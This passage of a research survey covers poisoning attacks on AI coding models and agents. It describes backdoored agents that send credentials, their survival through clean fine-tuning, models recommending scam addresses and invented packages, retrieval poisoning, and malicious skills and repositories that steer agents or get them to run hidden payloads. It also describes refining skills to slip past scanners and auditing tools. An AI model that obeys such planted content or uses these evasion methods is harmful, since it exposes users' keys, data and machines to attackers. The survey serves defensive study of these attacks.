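The researchers tested this with three Qwen models that work as coding agents. The trigger was a short comment in the task description or in something the agent read while working, such as a file. The payload was a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker. They planted the backdoor with about 2,300 pairs of examples, one with the comment and one without. To imitate a developer unaware of the backdoor, they then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 successful, harmless agent runs, followed by reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks. The table shows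 how many of 100 triggered prompts led to the malicious command, with one response per prompt.

| Model | Before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion weights | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, even though none of the examples contained the trigger. The same weights produce the harmless and the malicious responses, and the first steps of fine-tuning tended to make the malicious responses less likely. Reinforcement learning then had almost no further effect on the behaviour. One reason may be that it changed the models much less overall, since it used a learning rate a hundred times lower and ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000. Longer reinforcement learning might have had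 more effect.

The remaining 7% to 20% is still serious for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, because a single success can leak a password. However, the exact figures vary with the experimental setup. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the 7-billion-weight model sent the file in only 2 of 100 cases. In earlier experiments that divided the data differently, fine-tuning left the backdoor active in 40% of cases for this model and 49% for the smallest.

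Further training worked much better when the data was new. Another 3,100 updates on the original examples lowered the rate for the 7-billion-weight model from 20% to 17%, and training beyond that got it no lower than 16%. Switching to 4,871 unused examples lowered it to 2%. Those examples were runs in which the agent had failed, and the researchers did not check whether training on them damaged the model's ordinary work. They also show that an attacker can prepare a backdoor before release so that considerably more of it survives further training.

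Planting the backdoor made the largest model much worse at solving real software problems. It solved 33.7% of the tasks in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark before the attack and only 6.7% afterwards. A developer choosing a model to build on would probably reject it for that low score alone. The smaller models solved hardly any of the tasks even before the attack.

Clean fine-tuning did much less against the formatting trigger. Tran and colleagues trained poisoned versions of CodeQwen1.5, with 7 billion weights, on about 8,000 secure scripts. The attack's success rate stayed at about 98% for input validation and fell from 72.4% to 60.2% for SQL injection. They then repeated the defence with secure scripts in all five styles, including about 1,500 in Yapf's, which directly contradicted the backdoor. The rate for input validation still fell only to 88.6%. Without the trigger, the model's rate of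 vulnerable code rose from 2.8% to 20.5%.

Rubel and colleagues got the opposite result when they switched off the 4% of neurons least active on clean code and then fine-tuned the smallest CodeGen model on 3 gigabytes of clean data, the same amount as in the original fine-tuning. With the licence comment present, the share of file-sending suggestions that were insecure fell from 64% to 7%, about the same as without the comment. One backdoor, the copied iteration count, partly survived, with its rate falling from 68% to 15%.

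The amount of clean data probably explains much of this difference. Tran and colleagues used fewer clean scripts than the number of examples in even their smallest poisoned training set, whereas Rubel and colleagues used far more clean code than poisoned code. The planted behaviour also differed in strength, since one attacker controlled all of the training and the other only added files to the training data. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

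A developer can also design the further training to remove a backdoor. Huang and colleagues tested this on agents that use tools such as email and online banking, built on Qwen3 with 8 billion weights. Their triggers occur naturally, and included a place name, a range of network addresses, a language and a formal tone. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they plant a second backdoor with a trigger they do know and then train the model to ignore it. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time, and training the second away removed nearly all the rest. When the attacker had planted several backdoors at once, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a model that writes vulnerable code, where the payload is much closer to the model's normal output.

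### Who has to control what

These studies give the attacker very different powers, so their success rates don't measure the same danger.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Where the trigger comes from | Later clean training in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossen and colleagues | A small part of the fine-tuning data | The kind of request, or an added phrase | None |
| Rubel and colleagues | A small part of the training data | Text already in the victims' files | Pruning and 3 gigabytes of clean code |
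| Tran and colleagues | All the training and the prompt template | The victims' formatter | About 8,000 secure scripts |
| Zhan and colleagues | All the training before release | A comment the attacker plants where the agent will read it | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for agents |

Hossen and colleagues' attack is the closest to one on a commercial product, because the attacker could be an outside contractor who supplies fine-tuning data. They measured success rates of 75% to 87% for operating-system requests with no data filtering or further training, although real developers usually do both. Rubel and colleagues' attack requires even less access, but its results were much less reliable under the same conditions.

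A high success rate is unsurprising when the attacker controls all the training. Persuading people to use the model is harder. *Poison with Style* mainly provides evidence about models that programmers download from strangers. It provides little evidence on whether anyone could plant the same backdoor in a large company's model through public code. Zhan and colleagues' attacker has to get a developer to build on the model, and then get the comment into something the agent reads.

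No experiment has yet planted insecure code in the pretraining data of a large code model and followed its effect through all the later training. The closest is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), in which a backdoor planted at a poisoning rate of 0.1% survived clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in agents with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

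## Models that recommend malicious web addresses and packages

An attacker does not need to disguise insecure code if the payload is only the name of a web address or package. A program that sends data to that address or installs that package can be correct in every line and still give the owner of the address or package access to the user's data or computer. CodeBreaker's payloads had to be rewritten because scanners have rules for known insecure calls. Scanners have no rule for a name that nobody has reported yet, and they cannot rely on the program's structure because many legitimate programs share it.

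The attacker can also change what a web address or package name leads to. A server can work as advertised until enough people rely on it, and a package can start out harmless and become malicious in an update. A developer who checks a name while collecting training data therefore learns little about what it will lead to when the model suggests it.

Names also have a drawback for the attacker, because a hosting company or package registry can disable a name for everyone at once, whereas an insecure template call stays insecure in every program that contains it. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) found that recent models suggest 13 packages that once contained malware on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, but npm had already replaced all 13 with placeholders.

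### The Solana trading script

In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader with the username r_cky0 reported losing about $2,500 after running a script that ChatGPT had written. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversation, which the trader published. The trader asked for a script to buy a certain token. ChatGPT first wrote one for the wrong blockchain, Ethereum, and after a correction wrote a general script for Solana using a legitimate library. The trader then specified that the script had to buy from Pump.fun, a popular trading site, and the next version sent the purchase request to a fraudulent service.

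That request included the wallet's private key, which gives anyone who has it full control of the money. Legitimate services never ask for the key, because the user's computer signs each transaction with it and sends only the signature, which the service can check without knowing the key. The script had errors, and the victim debugged it with ChatGPT over several rounds before it ran. Within 30 minutes, the thief had emptied the wallet. According to heise online's article *ChatGPT*, it was the victim's main wallet, not a test account.

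Anyone who knew how wallets work would have seen the flaw in this script and rejected it, whatever address it used. A better-designed scam would ask for something a real service also needs, such as a password for that service.

Pump.fun had no official interface for programs to trade on it. The fraudulent service claimed to provide one, and its documentation used the same key words as the victim's request. The scammers had spread this documentation across GitHub, Postman (a platform where developers share and test web interfaces), Stack Exchange and Medium. GitHub quickly removed a repository that the victim reported, but Chen and colleagues found the service still running in August 2025 at a slightly different address.

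ChatGPT more likely got the address from a live web search than from its training data. An editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* points out that the victim's screenshot shows a "sources" section, which suggests that ChatGPT had searched the web. The same article reports that the scammers had registered the domain only two months earlier. Chen and colleagues list October 2023 as the end of the training data for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. That is almost a year before the domain was registered. However, OpenAI may have trained the model further on newer data, so the address could still have come from training.

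If the address came from a search, this was context poisoning, and the model's weights were not the cause. Chen and colleagues use the case to introduce the danger of contaminated training data, but their study excludes anything a model finds through a search engine.

It is also unclear whether the scammers wrote the documents for models or for people. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, treated the case as AI poisoning. Another firm, Scam Sniffer, said a GitHub user had created several repositories to manipulate AI models. Chen and colleagues think the scammers wanted to reach both models and human developers. None of these accounts includes direct evidence of the scammers' intent, and documents full of the right keywords would also attract programmers using an ordinary search engine.

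A similar campaign promoted another fake Solana service. SC Media reports that the security company Netcraft found dozens of GitHub repositories that were part of it, along with tutorials, forum answers and developer accounts with invented biographies. Netcraft believes the campaign was meant to poison the training data or search results of coding assistants. At least five victims copied the malicious code into their own public projects, and some appear to have used AI to write code. Those copies could also end up in training data, and checking for fake accounts would not remove them because they come from real developers.

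### From scam pages to coding requests

Chen and colleagues built Scam2Prompt to test whether models also produce scam addresses without searching the web. They started with two public blocklists, of 187,555 and 119,828 addresses, and found 28,570 pages they could still read. Three language models then turned the text of each page into short coding requests. The researchers told these models to use several key words from the page and to write requests likely to lead a model to it.

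This produced 265,114 requests. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) each answered every request once. The researchers extracted every web address from the code and counted a program as malicious if at least one of three detection services flagged an address in it. The average rate of malicious programs was 4.24%, with individual rates from 3.19% to 5.94% depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code. In total, 43,813 of about 1.06 million programs contained a flagged address.

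Every request behind the 4.24% figure came from a scam page, so the figure does not describe everyday programming. Chen and colleagues' conference slides describe the subjects as "sensitive topics frequently exploited by scammers". Many requests also name the fraudulent service. One is for code to check in for a flight through a particular travel site, and another is for code to connect to a particular shop's payment system. A programmer who makes such a request has already found the fraudulent service, and the model only supplies the technical details.

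The malicious answers were also concentrated in a small share of the requests. All four models produced flagged addresses for the same 3,150 requests. If each model had done so independently for about 4% of requests, all four would have coincided on about one request in the whole set. Of the 3,150 requests, 1,991 (63%) contained a known scam address or domain.

The researchers conclude that scam sites have contaminated training data on a large scale. This is plausible, but the experiment can't fully separate addresses a model memorized in training from those it inferred from the request. In the paper's worked example, the request names a Bitcoin-mixing service whose name is also its web domain. All four models used that domain in their code, which they could do without having seen the site in training. One of the newer models tested later added a comment that the address was an assumption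 and that the user should check it.

The overlap between the models' addresses is also consistent with partial guessing, because the models often named the same site but filled in the rest of the address differently. All four produced 2,029 of the same malicious domains but only 1,119 of the same full addresses, and GPT-4o produced 4,713 full addresses that the other three did not. The models may have named the same sites because their training data was similar or because they all received the same request.

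The audit found scam sites that the blocklists had missed. The maintainers of the blocklist for MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, confirmed 62 of these sites and added them. The 62 sites were still active at the time, more than a year after the models' training data ended.

### Testing newer models

The researchers then built a harder test from the requests for which all four models had produced a malicious address. They took all 1,159 requests that did not contain a known scam address and a random 400 of the 1,991 that did. Three of the researchers removed 182 that were not really programming tasks, which left 1,377. About half of these concerned cryptocurrency, and the rest included online shops, finance and web scraping.

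Seven models from 2025 answered each request once. The table shows how often their code contained a malicious address and how often a content filter blocked the answer. The last column covers only the 637 requests for which all seven models wrote code.

| Model | Malicious, all 1,377 requests | Blocked by a filter | Malicious, 637 shared requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
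| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 41.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 49.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best mainly because it refused many requests. On requests where all the models wrote code, its lead over GPT-5 was not statistically significant.

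The range of 12.9% to 47.3% measures how often newer models repeat failures that the four earlier models had in common. The researchers chose the 1,377 requests, about 0.5% of the original set, because all four had failed on them. The range therefore doesn't estimate the rate for ordinary programming. Chen and colleagues call it a stress test and warn against treating it as a base rate.

The figures can't show whether models are getting safer or more dangerous either, because the older models scored 100% on these requests by construction and almost any other model would look better. When the researchers reran GPT-4o on the same requests about two months later, its rate was 50.0%. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. Chance variation in the answers could also explain some of the drop, since the selection favoured requests on which GPT-4o happened to fail the first time.

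*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, notes that the labels come from automatic detectors and that the researchers reported no measure of agreement among the human reviewers. The review describes an earlier version of the test, with 1,559 requests, including the 182 later removed as unsuitable, and a range of 12.7% to 43.8%.

The *Scam2Prompt* project page lists no results for models released in 2026, so the current rate on this test is unknown. ChatGPT was still recommending scam addresses outside programming in June 2026. Futurism's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products* reports that it recommended fake versions of a defunct British shoe retailer's website to people who asked for the brand's bags.

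### Filters and web search

Chen and colleagues tested several defences on the 1,377 requests and the malicious code that the seven newer models wrote in response. General safety filters caught very little. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails blocked none of the requests and only eight of more than 3,400 malicious programs, even though the researchers had added a category for scam addresses to its instructions. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the 3,452 programs it checked. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 291 programs (8.4%), or 517 (15.0%) when the researchers also gave it the requests.

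These filters check whether a text looks harmful, and code that calls a scam service looks much like code that calls a legitimate one. *MalURLBench* (2026) suggests that models also have trouble judging the address itself. Its 61,845 test cases disguise malicious addresses by changing details such as the subdomain or path, and many worked against the 12 models it tested.

Web search helped more. The researchers gave GPT-4o a search tool and told it to check whether the addresses in its code were safe, which lowered the malicious rate from 50.0% to 29.4%. In the remaining cases, the search found nothing, the results did not clearly identify the scam, or the model used the address despite the evidence. Search can also expose a model to malicious addresses, because a scammer's documentation can rank well in the results. That is probably how the Solana address reached ChatGPT.

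Chen and colleagues recommend extracting every address from the finished code and checking it against scam databases before the user sees the code. They knew of no commercial model that did this. Their experiment can't show how well the check would work, because they used the same kind of database to determine which addresses were malicious. The check would catch all of those addresses by definition but could miss a new scam. The Solana scammers had registered their domain only two months before the theft.

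### Packages that do not exist

Programmers usually use some code written by others, which they install as packages from public registries such as npm or PyPI, the main registry for Python. Installing a package usually takes a single command. Package hallucination occurs when a code model names a package that does not exist. The command then fails unless an attacker has since registered the name, in which case it installs the attacker's package, which can run code on the user's computer. Security researchers call this attack "slopsquatting".

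A common cause is that models confuse the name used to import a Python library with the name of the package that contains it, which can be different. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model turns the import name of a well-known Google library into an install command for a package that isn't in the registry.

The attack needs no access to the model or its training data. An attacker asks popular models many programming questions, collects the package names in the answers, and checks which ones are not yet registered. Churilov estimates that a search covering five models and about 40,000 questions costs around $1,160. Registration is free, and neither npm nor PyPI reviews a new user's first upload.

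The attack works only if models invent the same names repeatedly. *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, says a security researcher tested this by registering an empty package under a name that models often invented. The package was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months and appeared in the installation instructions of a large technology company's project. Download counts include downloads by automated systems that copy or scan registries, so the number of people who installed it may be much lower.

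*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) is the study that most later work uses for comparison. Its 2024 version reports on 576,000 code samples from 16 models. The models recommended packages that did not exist 19.7% of the time, inventing 205,474 different names. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

In April 2026, Churilov put the same questions to five more recent models, collecting one answer per question. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4 mini) of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. The best of these models did no better than the best in the earlier study, but the gap between commercial and open models had closed. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a rate of 4.8%. The questions have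 been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them, which would make the rates lower than they would be for new questions.

The earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, 4.6% to 6.1%, but they relied on outdated package lists and counted some correct import names as invented. The revised figures come from checking each name against the live registries in November 2026.

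Small models that people run on their own computers still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended did not exist. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights reached 63.1% for packages in the programming language Rust.

Programs in the language Go often name a package by its web address on GitHub. In *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), one small model invented more than half of the GitHub addresses it gave for Go packages. An attacker could try to create the missing repository instead of registering a name with a central registry.

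In July 2026, researchers demonstrated a related attack called HalluSquatting. They predicted which nonexistent code repositories a model would name, so that an attacker could create them and fill them with malicious instructions, according to *HalluSquatting*, an article on the French site Developpez. Kovacs (2026) reports in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that this let the researchers run their own code through popular AI assistants. Nine popular AI platforms were vulnerable, according to Cawley (2026) in *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked*.

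A model can also take a wrong name from genuine documentation rather than invent it. *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (The News International, August 2026) described files that companies publish to help AI agents use their websites, some of which pointed to packages that nobody had registered. Researchers registered one of these names, and in less than an hour a large company's coding agent had followed the published instructions and contacted their server.

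### How often attackers register invented names

All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An attacker who registered one of these names could therefore reach users of several companies' models. Four of the npm names are in an organisation's reserved namespace, where outsiders can't register anything. Churilov suggests that the models share these mistakes because they learned from the same tutorials, which often refer to a package by an informal name, or because they apply naming conventions too widely.

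Churilov accidentally left the list of shared names public from April to November 2026, which made it possible to test whether attackers use such lists. Over about six months, someone registered 1 of the 104 shared names, compared with 24 of the 2,178 other invented names, or about 1% of each group. Publishing the list had no visible effect, but the study was so small that a rise from 1% would have been detectable only if the rate had reached about 10%.

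At least one of the 25 new packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two others were empty, the one from the public list and one whose publisher said they were only reserving the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Some may belong to attackers, but researchers and defenders also register such names, and a programmer may have chosen one by coincidence.

These figures suggest that few attackers were registering the names that leading models invent, even though it costs almost nothing. The results for small local models are less reassuring. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names they hallucinated already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or ones with names resembling a well-known package. Churilov excluded names that were already in use when the model produced them, so the two results don't conflict. They show that checking whether a package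 exists is not enough. PackMonitor, for example, prevents a model from naming any package that isn't on an approved list, but it offers no protection if the list already includes the attacker's package.

### Training a model to favour a name

An attacker who registers a package name that a model invented can exploit only the mistakes the model already makes. Poisoning the training data could let the attacker choose both the name and the kind of request that leads the model to suggest it. A package name is a short payload, like the ECB option that Schuster and colleagues planted in 2020, so a model should learn it easily.

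The attacker's main obstacle would again be clean code, since most common tasks have a well-known package that appears in thousands of files. The attacker has the best opportunity when people want to do a task for which no legitimate package or service exists, as with automatic trading on Pump.fun. The attacker's documentation may then make up most of the model's training data on the subject.

There is little direct evidence that anyone has poisoned training data to make a model recommend malicious addresses or packages. None of these studies planted a chosen address or package name in training data and then measured how often the model recommended it. The Solana address probably came from live search rather than training data. Scam2Prompt makes it likely that models have learned some scam addresses, but it doesn't show that the scammers intended models to learn them. ImportSnare steers a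 model towards an attacker's package through documentation the model reads while working, and malicious skills (sets of instructions for agents) can do the same, but neither changes the model's weights.

In Churilov's results, at least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had previously been used for packages containing malware. The models may have learned these names from web pages that promoted the malware. But malware distributors and models both come up with plausible names, so they could also have arrived at the same ones independently.

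Churilov also discusses a less direct route called "oracle poisoning". Some of the *We Have a Package for You!* researchers have developed a way to train models not to invent packages, using the registry to decide which names are real. If an attacker registers an invented name first, the name would count as correct in training, which could strengthen the model's preference for it. This would rarely happen by chance, since only about 1% of the invented names were registered in six months, but an attacker could register the most useful ones on purpose.

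Registration could also affect training without any such plan. Once someone registers an invented name, programs that use it no longer fail, so programmers may leave it in their public code. The empty test package reached a large company's installation instructions this way. Later models may learn the name from those files and suggest it because people use it.

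## Poisoned documentation and repositories read while the model works

Many coding assistants look up manuals, example code or project files before they write, so an attacker who wants a model to name a certain package can plant the name in one of those documents instead of in the training data. The planted document can affect the answer as soon as the assistant reads it. This is context poisoning, which was probably also behind the Solana theft.

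### How retrieval works

Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, describe a typical system. When a programmer asks for, say, a function that downloads a file, four things happen:

1. An embedding model turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It has already done this for every document in the database.
2. The system ranks the documents by how similar their numbers are to those of the request. A common measure is cosine similarity, q·d / (|q| |d|), where q and d are the two lists. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Some systems then have a slower model read each of the best candidates together with the request and rank them again.
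3. The system inserts the top few documents into the prompt, next to the request.
4. The model writes code based on the whole prompt.

A planted document therefore works only if the system retrieves it and the model then follows it. The overall success rate is the share of requests for which the system retrieves the document, multiplied by the share of those cases in which the model follows it. In one test by Gadey and colleagues, the system retrieved a planted example for 8 of 50 requests (16%), and the model copied the weakness in 6 of those 8 (75%), for an overall success rate of 12%.

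Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli (2025), in *RAG-PULL*, tried to improve the first step by adding invisible characters that make the retrieval system rate a request and a piece of code as more similar. They came close to 100% only when they altered the programmer's request as well as the planted code. To alter the request, an attacker would need to control something like a website that rewrites people's prompts.

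### Manuals that recommend an attacker's package

In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) planted manuals that recommend an attacker's package in place of a popular library. Without such documents, models tend to choose from a few well-known packages. When the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 complete a line that imports a machine-learning package, it chose scikit-learn in all 100 trials.

The attack depends on what the paper calls dual trust: the model trusts the manual, and the developer trusts the model. The developer copies the code, gets a missing-package error, and installs the package. Many chat interfaces don't show by default which documents an answer draws on, so the developer may never see the planted manual. The experiments measured only the model's trust, so the developer's remains an assumption. Most programmers in the small CodeBreaker study accepted insecure suggestions, but installing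 an unfamiliar package is a separate step that might make a developer reconsider.

The researchers built databases for three programming languages and retrieved ten documents per question. They used 80% of their questions to work out what programmers were likely to ask, and tested the attack on the rest. Each model answered each question once, and an attack succeeded if the attacker's package appeared in an import statement. The table shows average results over six models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic.

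| Language | Package names tested | Average success | Best result for one name on one model | Planted documents among the ten retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12 | 19% | 68% | 4.0 to 7.4 |
| Rust | 5 | 37% | 96% | 3.9 to 9.4 |
| JavaScript | 4 | 7% | 16% | 1.7 to 2.7 |

The paper's headline figure, over 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib, describes the attack's best cases. For matplotlib, one model reached 68% and the other five ranged from 3% to 27%. The researchers attribute the low JavaScript results to the language's more flexible ways of importing packages. The results may also be low because fewer planted documents reached the prompt, as the last column shows.

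Ye and colleagues also report that models favour reassuring names such as "safe", "robust" and "v2", but their comparison of names doesn't support this. They tried five names for a fake version of seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Averaged over the six models, `seaborn_safe` succeeded 22% of the time and `seaborn_v2` 17%, but `malware_seaborn` succeeded 38% of the time. Every seaborn result is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that there were only 15 test questions, so the differences may be due to chance. Still, an openly suspicious name didn't stop the attack from working. Misspelled names often did worse, probably because models correct them. A misspelling of the `requests` library worked on only one of the six models, at 12.5%.

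To find out how much poison the attack needs, the researchers varied the number of planted matplotlib documents. Success with DeepSeek-V3 began to rise once they exceeded 3% of the documents that mention matplotlib, or 0.01% of the whole database. The 3% figure matters more because documents about other libraries hardly compete for the same questions. The main matplotlib test used far more poison, with planted documents making up 0.15% of the database. By the same arithmetic, that is at least about a third of its matplotlib documents.

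Careful preparation raised the average success rate on GPT-4o mini from 13% for a plain recommendation of the package to 33% for the full attack. But the researchers had tuned the documents to one retrieval system. On three others, the success rate for a fake scikit-learn package fell from 45% to 13% or less, so an attacker who guesses the victim's system wrongly could do much worse. The researchers also got Copilot and the code editor Cursor to suggest planted packages, but they did not measure how often this works. At the time, they knew of no real attack of this kind.

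### Vulnerable code examples

A planted document can also contain insecure code for the model to copy. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted existing vulnerable code in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*. With one retrieval system, a single example made about 48% of Code Llama's output vulnerable.

In CodePoisonRAG, the attacker instead writes an example for each task that programmers are likely to request, and chooses which weakness it contains. The researchers added 85 such examples in Java and C to a database of 12,053 secure ones, where they made up 0.7% of the total. All 85 ranked among the top three documents for the matching request. The model answered each request once, and the table shows how many of the 85 answers contained the planted weakness. The defence, CodeGuarder, adds security advice to the prompt.

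| Model | No defence | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama, 13 billion weights | 79 (93%) | 60 (71%) |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion weights | 68 (80%) | 34 (40%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 16 billion weights | 68 (80%) | 51 (60%) |

Some of these answers would have been insecure anyway. When the researchers replaced the planted examples with secure versions, 25 of Code Llama's 85 answers (29%) still contained the weakness. For cross-site scripting, 6 of 10 answers were vulnerable without the poisoned examples, and all 10 were vulnerable with them. The planted examples also had comments falsely claiming that the code was safe, but removing these comments made little difference, and the attack still succeeded 77 times.

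The perfect retrieval score is a best case, because each test request described exactly what one of the planted examples does. Rewording the requests made almost no difference, as the system still retrieved all 85 examples and Code Llama copied the weakness in 78 answers. But on the 50 tasks the attacker had not anticipated, the system retrieved planted code only eight times. The attacker therefore has to guess what programmers will ask for, though not how they will phrase it. All three models are small, and the study does not show how often a leading commercial model would copy the same examples.

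### Skills

A skill is a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells a coding agent how to do a particular kind of task. Similar files set out a project's coding conventions or preferred libraries. Once a user installs a skill, it can influence many later tasks, whereas a document in a database has to rank high enough to be retrieved each time.

In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used skills to make models name an attacker's package, an attack they call Dependency Steering. They compared skills that simply recommend the package with skills they had refined through repeated testing. The table shows how often the package appeared in the code or installation instructions. The models gave one answer per request, and each range covers four sets of requests.

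| Model | Plain recommendation | Refined skill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 2–13% | 39–79% |
| Phi-4-mini | 5–19% | 21–36% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | 15–67% | 32–90% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion weights | 10–63% | 52–94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion weights | 17–88% | 62–100% |

The largest Qwen model was the easiest to steer, perhaps because it follows instructions more reliably. The results for the refined skills are the most an attacker could achieve, because the researchers did not require these skills to look harmless. When they removed the package's name from a skill or heavily disguised it, success fell to zero. They also measured only whether a model named the package, not whether anyone installed it.

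Two of three static scanners reported nothing wrong with the refined skills, and the other rated them low-risk. One of four AI-assisted auditing tools flagged them, as did a sandbox that ran each skill and monitored its behavior. The researchers then used feedback from these two tools to revise a skill for the smallest Qwen model. The auditing tool no longer flagged it, and the sandbox rated it suspicious instead of malicious. The revised skill still worked for 66% of requests, down from 90%.

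Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, tested whether agents would run malicious code from a skill. They hid the code in the examples and configuration templates of the skill's documentation, which agents tend to copy. They used a model to expand 81 handwritten skills to 1,070, and gave each to eight combinations of agent software and model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code never ran the payload when directly instructed to, but it ran 25 of the payloads hidden in documentation. The table shows how many of the 1,070 payloads three models ran in two kinds of agent software.

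| Model | In Claude Code | In OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 (2.3%) | 115 (10.7%) |
| GLM-4.7 | 26 (2.4%) | 290 (27.1%) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 142 (13.3%) | 273 (25.5%) |

Claude Code has its own permission checks, while OpenHands relied on the model to refuse. In the paper's figures, Sonnet 4.6 ran more than four times as many payloads without these checks, yet the paper concludes that they are almost redundant for a well-aligned model like Sonnet. MiniMax's rate in OpenHands is probably too low, because 64.5% of those runs ended in technical errors. All the tests assumed that the agent had already loaded the malicious skill.

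Static analysis caught 90.7% of the skills and missed 99. Of those 99, 27 (2.5% of all the skills) also got past the model's own refusals. Even at this low rate, an attacker could generate a thousand skills, test them in the same way, and publish only those that work. After the researchers reported their findings, the agents' developers confirmed four vulnerabilities and fixed two.

Malicious skills already circulate, though most resemble ordinary malware. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills in a snapshot of 98,380 and attributed 54.1% of the activity to a single operator. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public collection, and found that 607 (86.3%) contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake required package before starting the job.

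Checking a skill once may not be enough, because its instructions or code can change later. Constantin's (2026) *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that the security firm AIR got a harmless test skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents. Hoppe's (2026) *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* describes what appears to be the same test. The skill told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address, and the firm changed those instructions after the skill had passed review. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that criminals have used a similar delay, copying existing skills and later adding code that steals login details. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

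### Project files and repositories

Agents also look for instructions in the folder where they work, often in a file named AGENTS.md. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported finding such a file in a customer's Downloads folder (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). It told coding agents to install a package known to be malicious. According to David, the company says it stopped the agent before any code ran, although the headline of *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) suggests that the malware ran. In the company's own tests, similar files took control of both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code.

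A poisoned repository doesn't need to contain instructions. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) hid malicious code in copies of real open-source projects and gave agents ordinary tasks in them, such as fixing a bug. The attack works if the agent runs the project's code without noticing the payload, even though the agent didn't write it. The payloads sent out private data, deleted files, changed security-related values, or added a hidden way into the software.

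The researchers kept revising each repository until the attack worked against a particular agent or they ran out of attempts. They succeeded in 384 of 536 cases, with success rates ranging from 64.7% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8 to 75.0% for DeepSeek's agent with V4-Flash. This took 3,855 trials, or about ten for each success. A real attacker usually can't watch the victim's agent fail, but can test attacks on their own copy of it.

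Poisoned repositories prepared for one agent worked less often against others. Of the 384 successful repositories, 25.5% worked against each of Opus 5 in Claude Code and GLM-5.3 in OpenClaw, while 63.5% worked against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Changing the model within the same agent software moved the success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the software but keeping the same model moved it by at most 9.1.

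This seems to contradict Qu and colleagues' finding that GLM-4.7 ran eleven times as many payloads in OpenHands as in Claude Code. The likely explanation is that permission checks can stop an agent from taking an unusual action, but running a project's tests is routine and the user has usually already allowed it. The model is then the only safeguard left. A human developer who ran the same tests without reading the code would trigger many of the same payloads.

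### How this differs from poisoned weights

Context poisoning can take effect as soon as a search tool or database includes the planted page, whereas an attacker who poisons training data has to wait for a developer to collect the data, train a model and release it. Context poisoning also needs fewer documents. CodePoisonRAG used one per task, because a planted example only had to reach the top three search results, while a poisoned training file has to shift what the model learns from all the similar code.

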